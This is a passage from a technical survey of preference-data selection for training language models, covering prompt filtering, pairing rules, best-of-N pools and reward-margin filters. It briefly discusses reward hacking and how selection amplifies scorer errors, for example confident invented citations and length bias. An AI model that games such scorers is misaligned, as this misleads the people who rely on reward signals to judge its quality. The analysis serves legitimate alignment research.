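The experiment also lacks a control group trained on a random 10%, so the 1.8-point lead, which is close to the noise, might come from shorter training rather than from the choice of prompts. Still, the result suggests that most of UltraFeedback adds little once a model has trained on a well-chosen part of it. But pruning this heavily can hurt performance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a steep drop after its pipeline discarded the 90% of pairs with the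 smallest score differences, though that rule ranked pairs rather than prompts.

### Variance is not disagreement

Preference variance measures how much one reward model's predictions vary across a prompt's response pairs. Ensemble disagreement measures how much several models' predictions differ on the same pair, and averaging it over the prompt's pairs gives a score for the prompt. The average preference variance of the models in an ensemble equals the preference variance of their averaged predictions plus their average disagreement. A single reward model's preference variance therefore mixes preferences on which the models agree with ones on which they disagree.

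The table shows three prompts, each with two responses and two reward models.

| Prompt and responses | Reward margins from the two models | Average preference variance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question with a right and a wrong answer | 3 and 3 | 0.205 | 0 |
| A request for feedback on a poem, with a blunt and a gentle reply | 3 and −3 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| "Are you an AI assistant?", with two similar replies | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

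A new label on the factual question would give the reward models almost no new information, though the pair could still help train a policy that sometimes produces the wrong answer. On the poem, the reward models predict opposite human preferences, and a label would help show which prediction is right. Preference variance is thus better suited to choosing prompts for training the policy, and disagreement between reward models is better suited to choosing prompts for new human labels. Other rules score prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses or by optimal design.

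Using disagreement requires an ensemble whose members differ meaningfully. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several scoring layers on top of one 2-billion-parameter model, all with the same data, and the layers still scored the same responses differently. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which studies models that grade individual reasoning steps, found that ensemble disagreement and a single model's uncertainty are complementary signals for choosing what to label.

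Few studies cleanly test disagreement as a rule for choosing prompts. The closest is Gleave and Irving's, in which the rule did not beat random selection on comparisons of summaries. Their candidate comparisons were probably mostly about different source texts, so the rule chose prompts and response pairs together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) mainly develops a theory of what disagreement cannot detect. It cites Gleave and Irving's result, and its only test of training on prompts chosen by disagreement is an exploratory pilot.

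Suppose $J$ judges score responses on a common scale, each with error variance $s^2$, and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{disagreement} = s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho), \qquad \text{error variance of the average} = s^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

The two quantities always add up to $s^2$. With five judges, independent errors and $s^2 = 1$, disagreement is 0.8 and the averaged score has an error variance of 0.2. If the correlation between errors is 0.8, disagreement falls to 0.16 and the error variance rises to 0.84. So among prompts on which the individual judges are equally inaccurate, disagreement is highest where their average is most reliable. If all the judges overrate confident but false answers, a disagreement rule will skip the prompts that expose the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal such a shared error. Finding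 it requires an outside check, such as a program that verifies answers.

### Filtering by the rejected response

Yu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of variable responses, arguing that an unclear prompt leaves the user's intention uncertain, so some responses fit it and others miss it badly. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), samples 64 responses to each prompt and uses ArmoRM, a public reward model, to pick the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. It keeps a prompt only if the rejected response is above the median for rejected responses in both score and length, and the score gap between the two responses is below the median gap. This filter kept 4,538 of 20,000 WildChat prompts.

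The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the remaining prompts and compared RIP with other filters.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4% | 37.9 |
| AI judge rates the prompt as useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5% | 42.0 |
| Difficulty, by number of topic and intent tags | 10,000 | 46.3% | 39.0 |
| Diversity of tags | 9,952 | 40.1% | 40.4 |
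| High word overlap between the two responses | 9,904 | 49.0% | 42.6 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 |

RIP is far ahead on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, its lead over the word-overlap filter and the AI judge is smaller than each score's uncertainty of about two points. RIP produced a much clearer gain with Llama 3.3 70B, raising the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9.

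Most of the benefit seems to come from filtering on the rejected response rather than on the margin. Keeping the 40% of prompts with the highest-scoring rejected responses achieved almost three quarters of RIP's gain on a validation set scored by ArmoRM. Dropping the margin rule from the full method lowered the length-adjusted win rate only from 57.8% to 57.1%. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, the best filter kept the half of the prompts with the longest rejected responses and raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%. This is weak evidence that human scores can replace ArmoRM's in the full method.

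A low-scoring rejected response might mean that the pair was badly chosen rather than that the prompt was bad. To check this, Yu and colleagues kept every prompt but paired the best response with one at the 25th percentile instead of the worst one. The win rate stayed at 48.2%, so removing prompts accounted for the gain.

The margin results conflict with the case for preference variance. On the validation set, the half of the prompts with narrow margins beat the unfiltered data, while the half with wide margins did worse. The two teams started from different data, which may explain the conflict. GPT-4 rated about 32% of the WildChat prompts as low-quality, so wide margins there often come from confusion. Guo and colleagues used datasets that others had already curated, where a wide spread is more likely to mean that the model only sometimes gets a sensible request right. The worst of 64 responses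 also reveals rare failures that a sample of five usually misses. No experiment has compared the two rules on the same pool of prompts.

Djuhera and colleagues report that "RIP-style" filtering does not work well, but they reversed RIP's rule by keeping the pairs with the largest margins. Their result is therefore evidence against choosing wide margins, not against RIP.

Builders can also repair unclear prompts instead of dropping them. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that a better-written instruction improves the weaker responses, which narrows the margin between chosen and rejected. It adds that pairs with a wide margin give small gradients, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. Both can be right at different points in training, because the DPO weight shrinks as the policy learns a pair. A wide-margin pair therefore gives a consistent gradient at first and a weak one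 later.

Yu and colleagues also had the model write 20,000 new prompts, using their selected prompts as examples. After a second round of filtering, the new prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 60.2%, but the Arena-Hard score fell slightly, to 42.1.

### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, builders can measure difficulty directly. They let the model attempt each problem several times and drop the problems it always or never solves. *Prune as You Generate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues) explains why this helps reinforcement learning methods that grade each attempt against the others on the same problem. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, their rewards hardly vary and the model gets little signal. Such problems also can't supply preference pairs, which need one right answer and one wrong one.

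A pass-rate filter is closely related to preference variance. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, two attempts have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$. A pair with different outcomes contributes at most 0.25 to the preference variance and a pair with the same outcome contributes nothing, so the variance is at most $p(1-p)/2$. This limit is highest when the model succeeds half the time and zero for problems the model always or never solves.

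The filter can remove problems that are hard for the model but not impossible. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, it fails all of eight attempts about two times in three. Dropping such problems saves computing time but removes some that the model could learn a new skill from. Making more attempts per problem reduces this error but takes more computing time.

### How prompt filters fail

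A filter that scores prompts one at a time can unintentionally change the mix of topics. Djuhera and colleagues combined five datasets and kept the prompts that an AI judge rated good or excellent and whose chosen responses scored well. Information requests made up 29% of the resulting dataset, compared with 49% of TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Reasoning tasks made up 6%, compared with 19% of TuluDPO. The paper elsewhere gives TuluDPO's share of information requests as 38%, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

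Average benchmark scores still rose slightly, which hid a drop of about one point in instruction following for both trained models. The team then added 17,000 mathematics and coding examples, followed by 3,000 information and reasoning examples with prompts of only average quality. Instruction following recovered and ended above TuluDPO's level. Setting a quota for each topic before filtering would guard against the same problem.

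Harmful requests can have high preference variance because some responses comply and others refuse. Guo and colleagues give "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a high-variance prompt. Such prompts can be valuable if the reward model scores the refusal higher. But reversing the sign of every score leaves preference variance unchanged, so the prompt ranks just as high if the reward model scores the harmful answer higher.

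RIP has the opposite problem. GPT-4 refused 12% of the WildChat prompts at least once in three tries, and RIP removed all of these prompts because refusals tend to be short and low-scoring. The policy then has no comparisons from which to learn when to refuse. Yu and colleagues suggest that the filtering could make models safer, but they leave safety tests to future work.

Their figures also link wide margins to problem prompts. When margin was the only filter, 8% of the prompts it kept were unsafe and 27% were low-quality. If the filter cut at the median, as RIP does, the wide-margin half it removed was about 16% unsafe and 37% low-quality. Ambiguous requests can also produce wide margins. For example, if a user writes "make it shorter" without including a text, one response may sensibly ask for it while another invents a document. A builder who selects for variance should therefore remove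 unclear prompts first and handle harmful ones separately.

Scores also go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose a prompt's three responses first score 0, 0 and 3, and the policy then learns to write the good response every time. The scores become 3, 3 and 3, and the preference variance falls from 0.14 to 0, but a ranking made before training still places the prompt near the top. Guo and colleagues extend their bound to cover such changes by adding error terms to the original preference variance. One term is six times the distance between the old and new policies' distributions over pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of about 0.04 already makes this term as large as preference variance can ever be, so the bound guarantees little once the policy has moved. They instead use their experimental results to argue that old scores remain useful.

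*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) repeats the filtering before every pass through the data. The current policy generates one new response to each prompt, and a reward model compares it with the chosen response in the dataset. If the new response scores higher, the pipeline drops the example, because training on it would pull the policy towards worse responses than it already generates. This improved on ordinary DPO in tests with small models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

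The procedure never restores a dropped example, and it bases each decision on a single random response. If a chosen response is better than 90% of the responses the policy generates, it has a 10% chance of being dropped in each pass, or about 41% over five passes. Sampling several responses would make the decision more reliable. Pipelines that generate a new candidate pool in every round can do this with almost no extra computation for prompts still in use, but they must generate extra samples to check whether a discarded prompt has become useful again.

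## Sampling candidate responses and pairing them

For each prompt, a pipeline samples N responses and selects a pair from them. The pairing rule determines how good the chosen response is and how much better it is than the rejected one. It also affects how many of the scorer's mistakes enter the training data. All of these also depend on N, which a builder can raise by using more compute.

### Pairing by score

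Random, best-versus-worst and best-versus-random pairing all use only the scores. Best-versus-random pairing takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and draws the rejected one at random from the others. If the four answers about the blue sky score 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 and −0.5, the reward margin averages 1.32 for random pairing and 1.37 for best-versus-random, and is always 2.5 for best-versus-worst.

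The pairing rules differ more as the pool grows. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two scores in a random pair differ by 1.13σ on average at any N, while the average gap under the other rules grows with N.

| N | Best response above the mean | Best minus a random other | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.13σ | 1.13σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.37σ | 2.06σ |
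| 8 | 1.42σ | 1.63σ | 2.85σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 1.88σ | 3.53σ |
| 64 | 2.34σ | 2.38σ | 4.69σ |

Each doubling of N requires twice as much sampling but widens the best–worst gap by less than the last. Going from 4 responses to 8 adds 0.79σ, and going from 8 to 16 adds 0.68σ.

Best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairing both use the best response as the chosen one, so any difference in their results must come from the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024) in which the two rules performed about equally well across several tasks.

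### Rejection sampling

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that both responses in a pair should resemble what the finished policy would write, rather than a very good response and a very bad one, as in best-versus-worst pairing. DPO estimates the best policy under the drift penalty, and they reason that the ideal data for estimating a distribution come from that distribution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Nobody can sample from this policy directly before training, but one can sample from the starting model and discard responses so that the rest follow the best policy's distribution.

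Their method, RSO, first trains a reward model on human preferences. It then draws 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and goes through them repeatedly, accepting each response $y$ with probability

$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates it has not yet accepted. After accepting eight responses, it pairs them at random, and the reward model labels the pairs. With β at 0.5, the four answers about the sky have acceptance probabilities of 100%, 30%, 14% and 0.7% on the first pass.

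β reflects how much the builder trusts the reward model. As β approaches 0, only the highest-scoring responses are kept, and as it approaches infinity, all of them are. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on a summarization task, and 0.5 worked best.

If candidate scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, weighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$ raises the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. With an unlimited supply of candidates, two accepted responses would still differ by 1.13σ on average, like any random pair, but both would tend to score higher. RSO therefore mostly compares good responses with other good ones.

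Liu and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model separately on three kinds of pairs. An AI judge compared the three resulting models' responses with reference texts, and human raters chose the best of the three responses.

| Source of the pairs | AI judge's win rate, summaries | AI judge's win rate, dialogue | Human raters' choice, summaries | Human raters' choice, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
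| Existing human-labelled pairs | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| Random responses from the starting model | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

In dialogue, most of the improvement in the AI judge's win rate came from using the starting model's own responses with the reward model's labels. Rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. Human raters favoured RSO more clearly, especially for summaries.

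### Best and worst responses for reward models

An early use of best-versus-worst pairs was to train reward models. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a base preference model on half of a set of human comparisons of summaries. For each remaining prompt, they sampled 64 summaries and used the base model to pick the best and worst in a tournament. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human-labeled pairs and these artificial pairs. They tested the new model by measuring its agreement with unseen human labels and by having a separate model judge the summary that the new model ranked highest out of 64.

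| Data added to half of the human labels | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of the top-ranked summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The gains were similar to or larger than those from adding the other half of the human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest this is because the artificial pairs contained the policy's own responses, whereas the human labels covered text from other models.

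This procedure picks the pairs whose outcome the base model predicts most confidently, whereas classical query selection would pick the most uncertain ones. A person's label on an uncertain pair adds information, but here the base model does the labeling, and its label on such a pair only repeats its own guess. Random pairs include many of these guesses, which probably explains why they slightly lowered accuracy.

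Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's predicted probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then with a large enough pool the label on a best-versus-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% when ε is 0.1. The proof assumes that some pairs have a practically certain winner. It also assumes that the error limit holds for every pair, including the unusual responses at the extremes, where a model trained on ordinary text is most likely to be wrong. Pace and colleagues warn that choosing from a large pool could favor responses the base model misjudges, though they saw no decline up to N = 64.

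### What reward best-of-N data teach

Pukdee and colleagues worked out which reward function a Bradley–Terry model learns from best-of-N data. They assume a labeller who always identifies the best response, and begin with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent sample.

Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of responses to prompt $x$ that are no better than $y$, so a response at the 90th percentile has $F = 0.9$. For $y$ to be the best of N, the other N − 1 responses must all be worse, which happens with probability $F^{N-1}$. Any of the N responses could be the best one. If scores vary continuously, $y$ is therefore $N F^{N-1}$ times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones. The learned score is the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant for each prompt:

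$$r(x,y) = \log N + (N-1)\log F(x,y)$$

The first term cancels between two responses to the same prompt. The learned margin between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles is then (N − 1) log(0.9/0.5). This margin is 0.59 at N = 2, which gives the better response a 64% chance of winning, and 4.1 at N = 8, which gives it a 98% chance. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so the margin partly reflects how the builder collected the data.

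The learned score keeps the true ranking but depends only on percentiles, so it loses information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. It also stretches the bottom of the scale. At N = 8, the margin is 11.3 between the 50th and 10th percentiles but 0.67 between the 99th and 90th. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N, the score becomes $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, which stretches both ends equally.

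In an actual pool, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same N samples, so a perfect labeller always picks the better one. An unrestricted reward model could then increase its margins without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a suitably restricted model approaches the simplified results as N grows. Their bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) for best-versus-random pairs and exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs.

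### How large a pool to use for a reward model

A larger N widens the learned margins, so small estimation errors are less likely to reverse a ranking, but it also narrows the set of comparisons. As N grows, best-versus-random pairs come to compare only the top response with each of the others. Best-versus-worst pairs come to compare only the top and bottom responses, leaving out those in the middle. D-optimal design instead compares neighbours in the ranking when scores are widely spaced.

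Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with connectivity. For any two possible reward functions, they divide the average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs by the same average on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio. When it is low, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training data and still rank test responses differently. Margins grow in proportion to N, but connectivity can shrink exponentially.

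They therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, to make each comparison as clear as possible. When labels are plentiful, they recommend a small N and using the resources saved for more pairs. The case for a large N depends on how hard it is to find the best response. They say this takes at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Sixteen responses need four rounds and 15 comparisons. If people make those comparisons one at a time, the builder could have used the same effort to label 15 separate pairs. A large N works better where people can pick the best response at a glance, as with images.

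Two experiments partly support the theory. On synthetic data, large pools were better with few training pairs, but from 8,192 pairs onward N = 2 did at least as well as larger values. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points of accuracy. In a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and used an existing reward model as the labeller. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, using a quarter as many pairs but twice as many responses. Small pools eventually matched large ones but never beat them, so the reduced connectivity from large pools may matter less in practice than in the synthetic test.

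The source of the responses also matters. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when the pool has more responses of intermediate quality. On a safety dataset, sampling low-scoring responses more often improved accuracy, while sampling high-scoring ones more often clearly reduced it. Telling harmful answers from acceptable ones apparently requires some mediocre answers in the pool.

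### Why the worst response can be too bad

The evidence for large pools is weaker for training a policy. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on best-versus-worst pairs from pools of different sizes. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 responses, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring responses caused the decline, the team sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they selected seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that prompt's scores. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so the team built 21 datasets, one for each pair, and trained four models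 on each dataset.

The best datasets usually paired a response at μ + 2σ with one at μ − 2σ. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, compared with 43.1% for the maximum and minimum. A smaller set of runs with 400 responses per prompt showed the same pattern. These are the results with the highest-scoring response as chosen:

| Rejected response | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
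| Minimum | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise μ − 2σ for the rejected response, but anything from there up to the mean worked almost as well. The poor choices are the lowest-scoring responses in the pool and those nearly as good as the chosen one.

The average minimum of a normal sample falls below μ − 2σ when N reaches about 28. This may explain why, in the first experiment, 20 responses did slightly better than 5 and 60 did worse. In best-versus-worst pairing with 8 or 16 responses, the worst response still scores above μ − 2σ on average. Actual scores are often skewed, though, so 28 is only a rough guide.

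The team's theoretical explanation is that the gap between the best and worst scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the loss flattens and the model stops learning from the pair. However, their explanation puts the external reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't depend on them.

A more plausible version of the argument is that extreme pairs are easy to tell apart, so the policy may learn to separate them from a few obvious signs, after which they carry less weight in training. Consistent with this, the maximum–minimum dataset had the lowest training loss of the six the team tracked, despite its poorer win rate. Such pairs also teach the policy to avoid responses it rarely writes. The minimum of 200 normally distributed scores is on average 2.7σ below the mean, and the policy writes something that bad only about 0.3% of the time.

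The finding may not hold everywhere. Yu and colleagues used different prompts and a newer model, and the win rate hardly changed when they replaced the worst of 64 responses with one at the 25th percentile.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking the chosen response from the whole pool and using the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but for normally distributed scores it averages only μ − 1.16σ. The rule probably works because the range of good choices is so wide. With this rule, all four models generally improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, although Llama 3 8B Instruct dipped slightly at the end. In the runs with 400 responses, rejecting at μ − 2σ beat ordinary best-versus-worst pairing with five responses by about four points, but required 80 times as much sampling.

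### The quality of the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a compatible conclusion with a different method. In its experiments, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on various pairs of ranks. With UltraFeedback prompts, using the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected gave a length-adjusted win rate of 36.5%. Changing only the rejected response to the second best reduced the rate to 33.6%, while changing only the chosen response to the second worst reduced it to 25.8%.

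Another test kept the chosen responses the same but used worse rejected responses. This widened the average margin from 1.34 to 4.51 and added only 0.8 points. Best-versus-worst pairs did well here, but the worst of five responses is seldom extreme. Large pools therefore seem to help the policy mainly by supplying a better chosen response.

The paper also derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent:

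$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the result is exactly $\pi_w$. The paper concludes that one shouldn't expect a policy to become much better than the chosen responses it is trained on.

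But β is usually closer to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one is an independent sample from the reference model, the ratio is $N F^{N-1}$. The optimal policy then matches the best of (N − 1)/β + 1 responses. With N = 5 and β = 0.1, that is the best of 41, even though each chosen response was only the best of five. Training normally stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows that DPO can push a policy past its examples, in whatever direction separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

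### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, rely on this effect. They propose that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes. A small model writes every chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family writes every rejected response, so their recipe needs no scores.

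In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. When they instead used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the model learned to add more headings rather than to write three, and the average rose to 81.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues started from the data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had GPT-4o score responses from many strong models. They kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B with responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The trained model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the original data and 57.2 before training. The method saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling and used about 6% as much computation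 to generate responses as the original. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the preference labels, and replacing them all with GPT-4o's gave a similar average of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. If one teacher is more accurate than another, the difference between their parameters points partly towards the true parameters, even if both teachers are poor. The teachers' errors could make the student worse, but in high dimensions they are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors.

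A larger difference in quality between paired responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate response quality from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average difference reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it was before training. The researchers suspect the rejected responses were so good that DPO taught the model to avoid desirable behaviour.

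They also found little benefit from improving the chosen responses beyond the level of the model being trained, whereas *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found large benefits from better chosen responses. Both results could hold if many of the lower-ranked responses in the second paper's experiments were below the level of the model being trained, but neither paper tests this. Their hypothesis has since influenced rules that select response pairs before judging them, including DRTS and DeltaUCB from Melikidze and colleagues.

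### When strong–weak pairs fail

Model size is a noisy preference label. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known correct answers. Exactly one response was correct in only 18% to 24% of pairs. In those pairs, the larger model's response was correct 85% to 89% of the time on search tasks, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. For one model pair, preferring the responses of a 7-billion-parameter search model over those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling did not improve a stronger student.

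In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from a 7-billion and a 3-billion model without checking any answers. It did about as well as when trained on pairs with checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using larger models for the chosen responses hardly changed the results in mathematics, the subject of the training data, but improved them in science and coding.

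They also trained on pairs in which the chosen response had the wrong answer and the rejected one had the right answer, and mathematics scores still rose slightly. All four combinations of right and wrong answers raised the average from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. This makes small gains harder to interpret, because some of the benefit may have nothing to do with which answer is correct. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the labels turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7.

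Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a dataset in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models and regenerated the responses with a single pair of models. The original data raised the average score of OLMo 2 1B, the model the dataset was designed for, by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models also did worse with single-pair data.

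Curci and colleagues blame the models' writing habits. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the stronger model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the weaker model's. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, and flips a coin when it doesn't distinguish the responses, is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the stronger of two models always supplies the chosen response and the weaker one the rejected response. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, guessing that responses with bullet points are chosen and those without are rejected is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. When many models contribute and a judge assigns the labels, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes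 rejected, so its habits tend to appear in both groups.

The data contained such shortcuts. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. Length can't be the whole explanation, since pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such bias and still did badly. But on mathematics prompts, a simple classifier using only formatting separated one OLMo 2 pair's responses fairly well and another pair's perfectly. During training, the policy also learned to rank single-pair data far more accurately than the original data, but its benchmark scores didn't improve to match.

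If habits are the problem, using more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores. Three of the four models they trained improved more than with single pairs; one gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. All four remained well below the results with the original data, so variety explains only part of the difference.

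Geng and colleagues matched judged data with two different starting models, using a Qwen 2.5 pair that Curci and colleagues never tested, so these results don't refute theirs. But none of the five other pairs that Curci and colleagues tried came close to the judged data. Builders should therefore test a strong–weak pair on a small scale before relying on it.

### How selection picks out the scorer's errors

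Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a pool makes the scorer's biases more visible. The highest-scoring response usually gets its score partly because it is excellent and partly because the scorer overrates it.

The harm this does depends on the kind of error. If errors are normally distributed, unrelated to quality, and account for a quarter of the variance in scores, they also account for a quarter of the average best–worst gap at any N. With 16 responses, 0.88σ of the 3.53σ gap is error and 2.65σ is a real difference in quality. The real gap keeps growing with N, so a larger pool still helps.

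Rare, large scoring errors are more likely to affect the chosen response as the pool grows. Suppose one response in a hundred contains something, such as a confident but invented citation, that makes the scorer rate it above all ordinary responses. A pool of 4 has a 4% chance of including such a response, compared with 47% for a pool of 64 and 87% for a pool of 200. Whenever one is present, the pipeline selects it as the chosen response.

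A consistent scorer bias, such as one toward length, affects every prompt. Suppose length is unrelated to quality but has a correlation of 0.3 with the scorer's ratings. If length and ratings are normally distributed, the chosen response is the longer one in about 60% of random pairs. In best-versus-worst pairs, it is the longer one about 78% of the time with 16 responses and 85% with 64. Best-versus-worst pairing therefore turns a mild bias into a reliable difference between chosen and rejected responses, even though the scorer is the same. The experiment with bold headings shows how much DPO can amplify such a difference.

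Liu and colleagues saw a small sign of this when they tried a tournament in which winning responses were paired again, which favours high scorers. For pairs from RSO, the tournament raised the trained policy's win rate according to the reward model from 92.4% to 93.4%, while the win rate according to a separate AI judge fell from 71.9% to 71.7%. Xiao and colleagues, however, found that taking the best of 200 or even 400 responses as chosen worked well as long as the rejected response was not extreme, at least with a strong reward model and ordinary chat prompts.

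Before training, builders can check for these problems with Curci and colleagues' measure, which works for any pairing rule. They calculate how often each simple feature, such as length or the use of lists, predicts the label on its own. If that rate rises as N grows, the larger pool is amplifying either a bias in the scorer or a real link between the feature and quality. Human labels on a sample of pairs matched for length can help distinguish the two.

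## Keeping or dropping pairs by reward margin

After forming and labelling its pairs, a pipeline can discard some of them before training. The usual criterion is the reward margin, the difference in score between the chosen and the rejected response. Researchers call pairs with wide margins easy and pairs with narrow margins hard. Some teams got their best results by keeping the easiest pairs and others by keeping the hardest. They disagree partly because they calculate the margin using scores from different models.

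### What the margins measure

An external margin comes from a reward model or an AI judge:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

It is negative when the scorer prefers the response that the labeller rejected. The implicit margin comes from a policy trained with DPO and is the quantity inside the DPO loss:

$$m_{\text{im}} = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)$$

Here $\rho$ is the same probability ratio as in that loss. The implicit margin measures how much training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

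Ranking pairs by implicit margin requires a model that has already learned some preferences, because every implicit margin is zero when DPO starts. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset to be filtered. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) used a published model already trained with DPO. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log probability per token.

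Two of these teams also combine the external and implicit margins. Huang and colleagues subtract the absolute value of the implicit margin from that of the external margin. Deng and colleagues convert each margin into a probability that the label is right and multiply the odds, so a low margin from either source counts heavily against a pair.

### One filter on five pairs

Consider five labelled pairs with these invented margins:

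| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Capital: the right capital city against a wrong one | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Proof: a complete proof against one with a gap | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Poem: two similar poems | 0.3 | 0.1 |
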